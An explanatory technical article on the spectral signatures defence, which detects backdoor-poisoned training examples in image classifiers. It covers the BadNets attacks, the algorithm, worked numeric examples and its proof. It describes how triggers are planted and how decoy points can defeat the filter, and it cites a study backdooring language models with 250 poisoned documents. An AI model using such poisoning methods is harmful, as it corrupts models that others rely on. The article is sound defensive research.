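# The spectral signatures defence against backdoor-poisoned training data

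## What is a backdoor in training data, and what can the defender do about it?

Spectral signatures is a method for finding and deleting training examples that an attacker has planted to corrupt a classifier, a model that sorts inputs such as photographs into a fixed set of classes. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) proposed it in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* as a defence against backdoors, which are hidden rules that a model learns in training. A backdoored model gives the output the attacker chose when an input contains a certain pattern, the trigger, and behaves normally otherwise. The defender takes the numbers that a trained model computes internally for each example, deletes the examples whose numbers lie furthest out along one direction, and retrains the model from scratch on the rest.

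### A one-pixel attack

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, including automobile, cat, deer and truck. It has 50,000 training images, 5,000 per class, and 10,000 test images, 1,000 per class (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each image measures 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image can be represented as a list of 3,072 numbers.

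Suppose an attacker wants an image classifier to label cars as cats. The attacker takes 250 pictures of cars, sets one pixel near the middle of each to the same shade of brown, labels the pictures "cat" and adds them to the training set. This changes three of the 3,072 numbers that represent each picture. Tran and colleagues ran this attack and remark that the pixel could be mistaken for dirt on the car. Cat is the target class, the label the attacker wants the classifier to give pictures containing the trigger, which here is the brown pixel. The 250 altered pictures are the poisoned examples, and all other examples are clean. The cat class now holds 5,250 images.

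Apart from the pixel, nothing in those 250 pictures suggests a cat. They show cars, as do the 5,000 clean pictures labelled "automobile". Only the 250 have the brown pixel, so the easiest way for a model to fit all the labels is to learn that the pixel means cat. The attacker can then add the pixel to a new picture of a car and expect the model to call it a cat. When Tran and colleagues added the pixel to the 1,000 test images of cars, their backdoored model classified 83.3% of them as cats, compared with 0.1% for a model they had trained on clean data.

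The attack has been traced to Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), who first tried it on handwritten digits in *BadNets*. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner of the image, where the original images are always dark. Gu and colleagues picked training images at random, added copies with the trigger and a false label, and trained a network on the expanded set. They tested all 90 ways of turning one digit into another, and in every case the single-pixel trigger failed on fewer than one image in a thousand. They then moved to photographs of American traffic signs. When the trigger was a yellow square the size of a Post-it note, the network mistook 90.3% of stop signs carrying it for speed-limit signs. They also stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network made the same mistake with 95% confidence.

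### What the attacker and the defender know

Gu and colleagues consider a customer who pays someone else, the attacker, to train a model. The attacker can change the data or the training settings, or even edit the finished weights by hand, as long as the returned model is accurate enough for the customer to accept. The attacker keeps the poisoned copy of the data and the customer has only the clean version, so a defence that searches the training data cannot help.

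The spectral signatures defence addresses a different setting, with a weaker attacker. Tran and colleagues assume that the attacker can see the training data, can corrupt part of it, and knows both the network's architecture and the training algorithm. But the user trains the network, on data from an outside source, so the attacker can influence it only through the planted examples. The attacker wants these examples to make the network assign inputs with the trigger to the target class without lowering its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

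The defender holds the whole dataset, including the poison, and can train a model on it and look at the model's internal numbers. The defender doesn't know the trigger, the target class, or which examples are poisoned. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), who adopt the same threat model for a later defence, *SPECTRE*, add that the defender has no separate data known to be clean, which rules out many other methods. Spectral signatures also needs an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples, which determines how many examples it deletes. The defender may not have this bound, and in practice it is likely to be a guess.

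A person looking through the cat class would notice the cars, and Hayase and colleagues concede that humans can easily catch mislabelled images of this kind. But the people who train large models often collect data from many sources because they need more of it than anyone can check by hand.

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) implements 32 defences and sorts them by the stage at which the defender acts. A defender can filter the data before training, alter the training procedure, inspect or repair the finished model, or screen inputs once the model is in use. Spectral signatures filters the data, but it needs a trained model to do so, so the defender must train twice.

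### Why test accuracy does not reveal the attack

The usual check on a classifier is its accuracy on test images not used in training. In the car example, Tran and colleagues' backdoored model classified 92.45% of the 10,000 test images correctly, against 92.67% for a model trained on clean data, a difference of 22 images. Some of their other backdoored models did slightly better than the clean one, so a defender can't use a gap of this size to tell whether a model has a backdoor.

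The test set does not reveal the backdoor because none of its 10,000 images is labelled "automobile" and has the brown pixel in the right place. Gu and colleagues made the same point about their digits: clean validation images never trigger the backdoor. Setting aside part of the suspect data as a test set would not help either. Any poisoned cars in it would be labelled "cat", the backdoored model would predict "cat", and the test would count the prediction as correct.

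Researchers measure the backdoor separately, through the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. The 83.3% above is an attack success rate. Computing it requires knowing the trigger, so researchers can use it in experiments but the defender in the threat model cannot. The rate can be above zero even without a backdoor, because a clean model also makes mistakes. In another of Tran and colleagues' test cases with cat as the target, a model trained on clean data put 8.0% of the triggered images in the cat class, so a rate of 8% in that case would not indicate a backdoor.

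*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) defines two further measures, alongside the attack success rate, for defences that delete data. The elimination rate is the share of poisoned examples the defence deletes, and the sacrifice rate is the share of clean examples it deletes by mistake. A high elimination rate does not guarantee a low attack success rate. If a defence deleted 90% of the poisoned cars, 25 would remain, and the defender would have to retrain the model to find out whether those were enough to bring the backdoor back.

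### Features and the direction of greatest variation

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies it by learned weights, adds learned constants and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer turns the result into a probability for each class. The feature representation of an input, or its features for short, is the list of numbers that a chosen layer produces for it. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Hayase and colleagues, this list has 4,096 entries. Each image can therefore be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 coordinates, and the poisoned cat class as a cloud of 5,250 points. The defender hopes that the 250 cars lie somewhat apart from the cats in this cloud, even though they share a label.

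A few terms from statistics describe the shape of a cloud:

- The mean is its centre, the average of the points coordinate by coordinate. Subtracting the mean from every point centres the cloud on zero.
- The variance of a coordinate is the average squared distance of its values from their mean. It measures spread.
- The covariance of two coordinates measures whether they move together. It is positive when high values of one tend to come with high values of the other, and negative when high values of one come with low values of the other.
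- The covariance matrix is the square table of all these numbers, with the variances on its diagonal. For 4,096 features it has 4,096 rows and as many columns.

A cloud can also be long in a slanting direction that mixes many coordinates. We can measure the spread along such a direction by dropping every point perpendicularly onto a line through the centre in that direction and taking the variance of the positions where the points land. If u is a vector of length one along the line and Σ is the covariance matrix, this variance equals uᵀΣu. The direction of greatest variation is the one that makes this variance largest.

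The direction of greatest variance goes by two names. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, show that it is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix Σ, which is the vector v that satisfies Σv = λv with the largest possible λ. The matrix scales v by λ without turning it, and λ is the variance along v. They also show that v is the top right singular vector of the centred data, written as a table with a row for each example and a column for each feature. Both calculations give the same line but leave open which way v points along it. This doesn't affect the outlier score in spectral signatures, because the score squares each example's position along the line.

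Jolliffe and Cadima illustrate the idea with 88 fossil teeth of an early mammal, each described by nine measurements. The direction of greatest variation accounts for 78.8% of the total variance and reflects overall size. The next direction, at right angles to the first, accounts for 16.7% and relates to shape. Palaeontologists suspected that the teeth came from more than one species, and plotting them along these two directions shows two groups, one compact and one looser. The groups separate by shape but overlap in size, even though size is where the teeth differ most.

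In a poisoned class, the top singular vector is the direction in which the examples differ most, whatever the reason. It separates poisoned from clean examples only if the poison contributes enough to the spread. If the cats differ more among themselves than the planted cars differ from the cats, the top direction may well reflect differences among the cats.

### Three ways to state the amount of poison

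Papers on backdoors nearly always give the amount of poison as a percentage, but of different totals. Tran and colleagues describe 250 images as 5% of a label. Hayase and colleagues state the same convention explicitly, dividing the number of poisoned examples by the number of clean examples in the target class, here 250 by 5,000. The theory behind the defence uses the contamination, which is the poisoned share of the target class after the poison is added, here 250 of 5,250, or 4.8%. Wu and colleagues follow the common practice of drawing the examples to be poisoned from the whole dataset at a given ratio, so 250 images are 0.5% of CIFAR-10.

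| Poisoned images in CIFAR-10 | Relative to the clean target class (5,000) | Contamination (share of the target class after poisoning) | Share of the whole dataset (50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 0.25% |
| 150 | 3% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| 250 | 5% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| 500 | 10% | 9.1% | 1% |
| 2,500 | 50% | 33.3% | 5% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 50% | 10% |

The table assumes that the poisoned images come from outside the target class. Drawing them at random from all ten classes would change the top of the table little and the bottom somewhat more. If 5,000 images were drawn at random, about 500 would already be in the target class, so 5,000 of the 9,500 images in that class would be poisoned, or 53%. It also matters very little whether the attacker adds new images, as Tran and colleagues do, or alters existing ones in place, as Qi and colleagues do with 150 images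 in their standard setting.

When there is little poison, the clean-class percentage and the contamination are close enough to interchange, but confusing either with the share of the whole dataset is a serious mistake. "5%" means 250 images in Tran and colleagues' experiments and 2,500 in those of Wu and colleagues, which makes a third of the target class poison. If r is the amount of poison relative to the clean class, the contamination is r / (1 + r). With C classes of equal size, r is C times the share of the whole dataset, so the same share contaminates the target class more when there are more classes. CIFAR-100, a related dataset, has 100 classes with 500 training images each, so poisoning 1% of it makes half of the target class poison, and poisoning 10% leaves one clean image in every eleven.

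The original paper's notation can also confuse readers, because it uses ε for three things: a number of examples in the algorithm, a percentage of added images in the tables of results, and the contamination in the theory.

There is good reason to give the number of poisoned examples alongside any percentage. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included a few documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when trained with 250 such documents, but none did with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the percentage would have been a poor guide to whether the attack worked. Pretraining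 text has no classes, so contamination in the sense above is not defined for it. For a classifier, contamination is still the most relevant figure for detection, because Tran and colleagues use it to state their argument for why the poison should stand out.

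## How does the method score, remove and retrain?

Tran and colleagues set out the defence as one short algorithm. The defender supplies the suspect training set, an untrained network, the layer to take features from, and an upper bound ε on the number of poisoned examples. Here ε is a count, such as 250 images, not a fraction.

1. Train the network on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. Take all the examples with one label, say the n images labelled "cat", and run them through the trained network. Record the feature representation R(xᵢ) of each image xᵢ, which is a list of d numbers.
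3. Average the n lists to get the class mean R̂, and subtract it from each list. The results form a table M with n rows and d columns.
4. Find the top right singular vector v of M, the direction of length one along which the class varies most.
5. Give each image the outlier score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)². The dot product is the image's position along v, measured from the class mean, and the score is the square of that position.
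6. Delete the 1.5ε images with the highest scores.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every other label, and pool the images that remain.
8. Reset the network to new random weights and train it on the pooled images. This second network is the output.

The defender doesn't need to find the trigger or inspect any images, but the method works only if the target class's v points towards the poisoned examples.

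### Ten points in two dimensions

Suppose a class has two features per example and contains eight clean examples, two at each of (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and two poisoned examples at (5, 0).

| Features | Examples | Minus the mean | Position along v | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 clean | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | 2 clean | (−2, 0) | −2 | 4 |
| (0, 1) | 2 clean | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 |
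| (0, −1) | 2 clean | (−1, −1) | −1 | 1 |
| (5, 0) | 2 poisoned | (4, 0) | 4 | 16 |

The first coordinates sum to 10 and the second to 0, so the mean of the ten points is (1, 0). The poisoned points have shifted it from (0, 0), the centre of the clean points. After subtracting the mean, the squares of the first coordinates sum to 44, the squares of the second sum to 4, and the products of the two coordinates sum to 0. The variance is therefore 4.4 along the first axis and 0.4 along the second, and v is (1, 0). The eight clean points have the same variance, 0.5, in every direction, so in this example the two poisoned points alone determine v.

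If the defender correctly assumes two poisoned examples, the algorithm deletes 1.5 × 2 = 3 points: both poisoned points and one of the two clean points at (−1, 0). These clean points tie for the third-highest score and lie on the opposite side of the mean from the poison.

### Why the algorithm takes one class at a time

All the poisoned examples carry the target label, so they form a much larger share of that class than of the whole dataset. In the car attack, they make up 4.8% of the class and 0.5% of the dataset. A network also learns features that distinguish the classes, so if the defender pooled all the classes before looking for v, the direction of greatest variation would mostly reflect differences between classes, such as between animals and vehicles.

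We can see this by adding a second class to the example, with eight clean points arranged in the same way around (0, 20). If the defender pools the two classes, v is almost vertical, because it runs from one class to the other. The three highest scores then all belong to clean points of the second class.

Because the method goes through every label, the defender does not need to know the target class. Some implementations let the user specify it. For example, BackdoorBench's *defense.spectral* treats every label as a possible target by default but also accepts a single label. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports testing the defence with the poisoned class known, and acknowledges that this assumption favours the defence and would not hold in practice.

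Scores from different classes can't be compared directly, because some clean classes vary more than others. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, therefore replaces each squared score with its percentile rank within the class, so that examples from all classes can go into a single list. This doesn't affect Algorithm 1, which uses only the order within each class, but it discards how extreme each score is. In the ten-point example, the poisoned points score four times as high as any clean point. After ranking, they are only at the top of their class, like the highest-scoring examples in every clean class.

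### Why the score is squared, and some alternatives

The method squares the score because software may return either v or −v. In the example, v = (1, 0) puts the poison at +4 and v = (−1, 0) puts it at −4, but the square is 16 both times. The absolute value would rank the examples in the same order, and Hayase and colleagues use it when they restate the method. (The last line of their pseudocode does not subtract the class mean, though they describe removing points far from the mean.) Squaring also makes the average score equal to the variance along v, which is 4.4 here.

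*SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) uses the signed position. The method is for federated learning, in which many clients train on their own private data and send only model parameters to a central server. Each client flags the examples whose position along v is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the class mean. In the ten-point example, the standard deviation is √4.4, or about 2.1, so the threshold is about 3.1. With v = (1, 0), the rule flags only the two poisoned points, which is a better result than Algorithm 1 gives. With v = (−1, 0), the poisoned points are at −4 and no clean point is above 2, so the rule flags nothing.

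The equations and pseudocode in Wehbi and colleagues' paper include no step that fixes the sign, so the spectral part of their method, as written, can miss all the poison in a class if the sign happens to come out wrong. Taking the absolute value would solve this. The effect on their results is hard to judge because each client also runs a clustering-based detector and takes the union of what the two detectors flag.

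Unlike with a fixed budget, the number of examples their threshold flags depends on the data, but it does not fall to zero on clean data. If the positions in a clean class follow a normal distribution, about 6.7% of them lie more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, or about 330 images in a class of 5,000.

Another alternative is to use more than one direction. At the opposite extreme from Algorithm 1, a defender could score each example by its squared distance from the mean, which counts all directions equally. Hayase and colleagues use a score that lies between the two, called the quantum entropy or QUE score:

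τᵢ = hᵢᵀQhᵢ / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ − I) / (‖Σ‖ − 1)).

Here hᵢ is the example's feature vector after centring and whitening, a rescaling that makes the clean data vary about equally in every direction. Σ is the covariance matrix of all the whitened features, including those of poisoned examples, and ‖Σ‖ is its largest eigenvalue. I is the identity matrix, and Tr(Q) is the sum of the diagonal entries of Q. Q gives more weight to directions with more variance, and α controls how much more. When α is 0, all directions count equally, and the score is the squared length of hᵢ divided by the number of features. As α grows without limit, only the top direction counts, as in Algorithm 1. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4.

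They compared these scores on whitened features, deleting 1.5 times the true number of poisoned images each time. In an attack with 500 poisoned images that all used the same pixel as the trigger, the top direction left 118 of them in the data, the squared distance left 3 and the QUE score left none. The top direction did badly because the poisoned features were spread in many directions, and v was 35.7 degrees away from the line joining the clean and poisoned means. In an attack with 62 poisoned images split among three trigger pixels, the squared distance left 22, while the top direction and the QUE score left 5 each. So a single direction can be the wrong choice even when there are many poisoned images, although these counts do not measure the original method, which does no whitening.

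### How many examples to delete

Tran and colleagues give no reason for the factor of 1.5. In their theory, the share of the class deleted equals the share that is poisoned. Deleting more than that helps when some clean examples score higher than some poisoned ones, or when the defender's bound is a little too low. If the defender assumes 250 poisoned images, the method removes 375, so it could in principle remove up to 375 poisoned images.

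Hayase and colleagues kept the factor for SPECTRE and tested how much it mattered in three pixel attacks. Once they had deleted more images than were poisoned, further deletions removed little more poison. But SPECTRE's scores separated the poison well in all three attacks. The factor should matter more when poisoned and clean scores overlap more.

Other versions of the method set the budget differently. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* uses a cut at the 85th percentile, which it describes as Tran and colleagues' default. Assuming 10% poison and multiplying by 1.5 gives the same cut. In that paper's tests, the cut selected 135 images when 100 were poisoned.

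The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defences, sets the expected poison share to 0.33 and the multiplier to 1.5 by default in *art.defences.detector.poison*. Multiplying the two, as Algorithm 1 would, gives a removal budget of 49.5% of each class, or 2,475 images in a class of 5,000. A user who keeps these defaults could discard almost half of a clean dataset. Because the settings can differ, two papers that both report results for "spectral signatures" may have used very different budgets.

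### The price of suspecting every class

Algorithm 1 deletes 1.5ε examples from every class, including those with no poison. If the defender assumes that at most 250 CIFAR-10 images are poisoned, the algorithm deletes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in all. If that bound is right, at least 3,500 of the deleted images are clean, which is 7% of the original training set. With a bound of 500, the algorithm deletes 7,500 images, and at least 7,000 of them are clean. With the bound of 250, a defender who knew the target class could delete 375 images from that class alone and might lose as few as 125 clean ones.

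With C classes, the defender loses at least (1.5C − 1)ε clean examples. For ten classes, this comes to 14 clean images for every poisoned image assumed. The loss is much worse with many small classes. CIFAR-100 has 500 images per class, so a budget of 375 would remove three quarters of every clean class.

Hayase and colleagues avoid most of this loss by first guessing the target class. They run SPECTRE on each class, whiten the features using only the examples it would keep, and choose the class with the highest average QUE score. This picked the right class in every attack they tested that succeeded more than 33% of the time. They also delete only 1.5ε images in total when testing the original method, so their comparison leaves out the losses in the other nine classes.

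Guessing which class is poisoned is risky because a wrong guess leaves all the poison in place. In *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022), too, the original method removes data from every class, while SPECTRE removes data only from the class with the highest QUE score. In one set of tests, SPECTRE removed 0.1% of the clean data and none of the poison in each of four attacks. Choosing the wrong class would produce this result, but the figures alone do not prove that this was the cause.

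### What happens when there is no poison

Algorithm 1 deletes the same number of examples whether or not the data contain any poison. If the class in the worked example had only its eight clean points, every direction would have the same variance, so the choice of v would be arbitrary, but the algorithm would still delete three points. On a clean copy of CIFAR-10 with ε set to 250, it would delete 3,750 images.

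The method produces a retrained network but does not determine whether the first one had a backdoor. The singular values might help with this. Tran and colleagues report that for clean pictures of cats, the largest singular value was 1.14 times the second largest, and adding poisoned pictures of cars raised this ratio to 1.83. For birds, adding poisoned pictures of planes raised it from 1.07 to 1.34. But they propose no threshold for calling a class poisoned, and two classes are too few to set one. Hayase and colleagues' way of guessing the target class cannot show whether there is a backdoor either, since some class always has the highest average score, whether or not the data is poisoned.

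Percentile ranks alone can't show whether data is poisoned, because every class has a top tenth. Tamang therefore counts an example as suspect only if it ranks in the top tenth of its class and a clustering method also flags it. The share of suspect examples is then used as a measure of risk for the whole model. On clean CIFAR-10 data, this share was zero in three of five training runs. In the other two, the combined rule flagged some clean images, so a non-zero share doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor.

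### Why the network starts again from random weights

Deleting images from the dataset does not remove the backdoor from the network already trained on it. A new network trained from random weights starts without a backdoor and can learn one only from poisoned images that the deletion missed. Continuing to train the old network on the remaining images would take less compute, but it may do little to remove the backdoor. If the deletion worked, almost none of those images contain the trigger, so the backdoor causes hardly any errors for training to correct.

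In federated learning the server cannot do this, because it never holds the data. Wehbi and colleagues instead have each client train a small generator, a network that produces synthetic images resembling those the client flagged, and the server averages the generators. Once the main model is finished, the server generates 1,000 synthetic images and trains the model for ten epochs, or passes over the data, to give every class equal probability on them. At the same time, it trains the model to keep classifying 500 clean reference images correctly. This avoids full retraining but requires clean data, which the defender in Tran and colleagues' threat model does not have.

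### Computing cost

A reviewer of Tran and colleagues' paper asked how much computation the singular value decomposition required and whether the method could work at a large scale. A full decomposition finds every singular vector of M, but Algorithm 1 uses only the first, v, which can be found by a simple procedure called power iteration. This procedure starts with any vector w, multiplies it by M and then by the transpose Mᵀ, rescales the result to length one, and repeats. Each round stretches w most along v, so w turns towards v.

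In the ten-point example, each round multiplies the first coordinate by 44 and the second by 4. Starting from (1, 1), the second coordinate is 9% of the first after one round, 0.8% after two and less than 0.1% after three. Convergence is slower when the two largest singular values are close together, as they are for the clean birds above, but in that case the data do not determine v well anyway.

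For a class of 5,000 images with 8,192 features each, a round of power iteration takes about 82 million multiplications. A full decomposition takes on the order of 200 billion, so power iteration needs far less computation even if it runs for many rounds. Hayase and colleagues use Krylov methods, which refine the same idea, in a part of SPECTRE that needs the top eigenvector of a matrix too large to write out in full.

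When Tamang computed the full decomposition on matrices of about this size, the default routine in NumPy, a standard numerical library for Python, repeatedly ran out of memory on a Windows machine that had plenty free. Tamang solved the problem by switching to a routine from the SciPy library. Computing only the first singular vector would also have avoided the problem, since his spectral score uses no others.

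For most defenders, training the network twice takes more computation than the rest of the method. Collecting the features takes one pass over the data, whereas each training run in Hayase and colleagues' pixel-attack experiments took 200. Across all their experiments, training and retraining used about 100 hours on graphics processors. The defences themselves used about 200 hours on ordinary processor cores, but that total covers three defences, including SPECTRE, which does far more computation than Algorithm 1.

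With ε set to 250 in the car attack, 46,500 of the 50,250 images remain, so the second training run takes about 93% as much compute as the first. The outlier scores do not depend on ε, so a defender who is unsure of the bound can compute them once and try several values, but has to retrain the network for each one.

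## Why should the top singular direction point at the poison?

The reason comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay accurate when some of the data are corrupt. A few outliers can shift the mean of a dataset noticeably only if they lie far from it on the same side, which also increases the variance in that direction. If the poisoned cars shift the mean of the cat class far enough, the direction of the shift becomes the direction of greatest variance, which is the one Algorithm 1 computes.

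A textbook chapter, *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation*, quantifies this. If outliers make up a share ε of the data and shift the mean by δ, they must lie on average δ/ε from the true mean in the direction of the shift, so they add at least ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. In the ten-point example, two poisoned points shifted the mean from (0, 0) to (1, 0), so ε is 0.2, δ is 1, and the outliers must lie 5 from the old mean, which they do. They contribute 5 to the variance around the old mean, or 4 around the new one. The clean points contribute the other 0.4 of the 4.4 found earlier.

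The effect matters most when there are many features. Suppose a class has 4,096 independent features, each normally distributed with variance 1. Nearly all the clean examples then lie about √4,096 = 64 from the mean. If an attacker puts 5% of the class at a single point 64 away, nobody can identify those examples by their distance, because the clean examples are about as far away. But the poisoned examples move the mean by about 3.2 and raise the variance in their direction from 1 to about 196. If the attacker scattered them in random directions instead, their effects on the mean would mostly cancel, and it might be impossible to tell them from clean data.

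That last case is harmless if the goal is only to estimate the mean. According to the chapter, a robust estimator needs to remove only the outliers that affect the estimate. Defending against backdoors is harder because a poisoned example can help plant the backdoor even if it doesn't move the mean of the features.

### The work behind the method

*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) gave the first efficient algorithms for several basic problems of this kind whose error does not grow with the number of dimensions. Its "crucial observation" is that a few corrupted points can shift the mean a long way only if many of them are very far out in some direction. *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) independently reached similar results, with an error that grows very slowly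 with the dimension. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) reduced the amount of data needed and extended the approach to any distribution with bounded covariance. Jerry Li co-wrote both Diakonikolas papers and the spectral signatures paper.

These algorithms filter the data in rounds. In each round, they look for a direction with more variance than clean data should have and delete points that lie too far out along it. They stop when no such direction is left. Algorithm 1 uses the same idea but runs only one round and removes a fixed number of points.

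The stopping rule relies on the converse result that if no direction has too much variance, the outliers can't have moved the mean far. The survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) describes this lemma, or some variant of it, as key to all known algorithms for robust mean estimation. *Spectral signatures and efficient certifiability* (2025), a set of lecture notes from the University of Washington, uses "spectral signature" as the name for the general phenomenon in which outliers that disturb the mean produce unusually large eigenvalues. A small top eigenvalue therefore shows that outliers haven't moved the mean far, though the class may still contain poison.

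### What the lemma claims

Tran and colleagues formalise the idea by modelling the features in a class as a mixture of two distributions, F = (1 − ε)D + εW, where D is the distribution of the clean features, W is the distribution of the poisoned ones, and ε is the fraction of poisoned examples. Let v be the top eigenvector of the covariance of F.

They call D and W *ε-spectrally separable* if some threshold t meets two conditions:

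- less than a share ε of the clean examples lies further than t from the overall mean along v;
- less than a share ε of the poisoned examples lies closer than t.

Their Lemma 3.1 gives a condition under which this holds. Write Δ for the difference between the clean and poisoned means, and ‖Δ‖ for its length. Suppose that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, and that

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

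By the lemma, D and W are then ε-spectrally separable for any contamination below one half. With 500 poisoned images among 5,500, ε is 1/11, and the means must be at least 8.1σ apart. With 250 among 5,250, they must be at least 11.2σ apart, because a smaller group has to lie further out to add the same variance.

The condition requires the poison to shift the mean by at least √(6ε)·σ. This is close to the smallest error that robust estimation can guarantee. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that if we know only that the clean data has variance at most σ² in every direction, an efficient algorithm can estimate the mean to within a constant times √ε·σ, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

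Separability in this sense doesn't guarantee that deleting the top ε share of the class will remove all the poison, although Tran and colleagues say it essentially does. With 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images, the definition allows up to 454 clean images beyond the threshold, and all of them could score higher than every poisoned image. In that case, deleting the top 500 images removes only 46 poisoned ones, and deleting 750, Algorithm 1's budget, removes 296. A defender would have to delete up to 954 images to be sure of removing all the poison beyond the threshold, and up to 45 poisoned images could still lie inside the threshold. Real scores are unlikely to be arranged so badly, but this is another reason to delete more than the assumed number of poisoned examples.

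### The proof, step by step

The proof first splits the covariance of the class into three parts:

Σ_F = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The first two terms are the spread within each group, weighted by group size. The third is the spread between the groups. The overall mean lies on the line between the two group means, at a distance of ε‖Δ‖ from the clean mean and (1 − ε)‖Δ‖ from the poisoned one. Squaring these distances and weighting them by group size gives (1 − ε)ε²‖Δ‖² + ε(1 − ε)²‖Δ‖², which simplifies to ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖². Because of the matrix ΔΔᵀ, all of this variance lies in the direction of Δ. In the ten-point example, the between-group variance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 25 = 4, as before.

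The next step shows that v must point roughly along Δ. The variance in the direction of Δ is at least ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², and v has the largest variance of any direction, so the variance along v is at least as large. The formula for Σ_F also limits the variance along v to σ² + ε(1 − ε)(v · Δ)², because the spread within the groups contributes at most σ². Putting the two together gives

(v · Δ)² ≥ ‖Δ‖² − σ²/(ε(1 − ε)).

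Under the lemma's condition, the term subtracted on the right is at most a third of ‖Δ‖². So (v · Δ)² is at least two thirds of ‖Δ‖², which means that v is within about 35 degrees of the line joining the two means. It also means that (v · Δ)² is at least 4σ²/ε. (Tran and colleagues' Lemma 3.3 states only 2σ²/ε, but their proof gives 4σ²/ε, and the next step needs the larger figure.)

The last step uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a finite variance: at most 1/k² of it lies more than k standard deviations from its mean. Tran and colleagues set the threshold at t = ε|v · Δ| + σ/√ε. Since the clean mean is ε|v · Δ| from the overall mean along v, a clean example beyond t must be more than σ/√ε from its own mean. This is at least 1/√ε standard deviations, so at most a share ε of the clean examples can be there. A poisoned example inside t must be at least

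(1 − 2ε)|v · Δ| − σ/√ε

from the poisoned mean. If this distance is also at least σ/√ε, then at most a share ε of the poisoned examples can be inside.

The published proof leaves out the factor (1 − 2ε). Restoring it changes the condition to

‖Δ‖² ≥ (σ²/ε) · (4/(1 − 2ε)² + 1/(1 − ε)).

With 250 poisoned images, the expression in brackets is 5.9, so the published constant of 6 is enough. With 500 it is 7.1, which exceeds 6, and it grows without limit as the contamination approaches one half.

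At high contamination the lemma as stated is false. Suppose there is only one feature, ε is 0.4, and the overall mean is 0. Let 40% of the clean examples be at 7 and 60% at 2, and let 40% of the poisoned examples be at −3 and 60% at −8. Each group has a variance of 6 and the means are 10 apart, so ‖Δ‖² is 100, and the lemma requires only 90. But any threshold on distance from the mean fails to separate the groups, because a threshold below 7 leaves at least 40% of the clean examples outside it, and a threshold of 7 or above leaves at least 40% of the poisoned ones inside. Tran and colleagues say that they chose the constants somewhat arbitrarily, and at the contaminations in their experiments a slightly larger constant repairs the proof.

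### Why the poison has to stay together

The lemma limits the variance of both the poisoned and clean groups. Lai and colleagues explain why a limit like this is necessary. An adversary who can place points freely can put a few far out on both sides of the mean, which adds a lot of variance without moving the mean. The adversary can then place the remaining outliers together in a direction at right angles to the top eigenvector.

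We can do this to the ten-point example by adding two more poisoned points as decoys, at (0, 10) and (0, −10). The variance is now 17 vertically and 3.8 horizontally, so v is vertical. The decoys score 100, the four clean points at (0, 1) and (0, −1) score 1, and the other points, including the two poisoned points at (5, 0), score 0. With four poisoned points, the removal budget is six, so Algorithm 1 deletes the decoys and those four clean points, and the poison at (5, 0) remains.

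A second round would catch it, since the remaining points differ only horizontally and the two at (5, 0) now score highest. The filters from robust statistics would run this second round. Lai and colleagues instead keep the top half of the principal directions, rather than only the first, because the mean shift must show up strongly somewhere among them.

An attacker who poisons images can't set their features directly, because the network computes them. A single trigger may well give the poisoned images similar features, but the lemma assumes the bound on the variance of those features without justifying it.

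### From distributions to a finite dataset

The lemma describes distributions, while a defender has a finite set of examples. The proof still works for a particular dataset because it uses only means and covariances, which we can calculate directly from the clean and poisoned examples. More data is needed only to know in advance that a sample will behave like the distribution it came from. Even when a distribution has bounded variance, a few extreme points can give a sample much larger variance in some direction. The University of Washington notes deal with this by counting a small share of the clean points as outliers.

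Tran and colleagues instead assume that no feature vector lies much further from its group's mean than is typical. Their finite-sample version raises the constant from 6 to 10, requires the poisoned fraction ε to be below one quarter, and holds with probability at least 90%. The number of examples, n, must be at least on the order of (d log n)/ε, where d is the number of features. Diakonikolas and colleagues need nearly the same number, on the order of (d/ε) log d, to estimate a mean when the clean data have bounded covariance.

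The image experiments have far too few samples to meet this requirement. With the 4,096 features that Hayase and colleagues use and 500 poisoned images added to a class, d log n/ε is about 388,000, which is roughly 70 times the size of the class even if the unstated constant is only 1. The finite-sample result therefore doesn't apply to a class of this size, and whether the lemma's condition holds there has to be measured.

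### Checking the condition against real features

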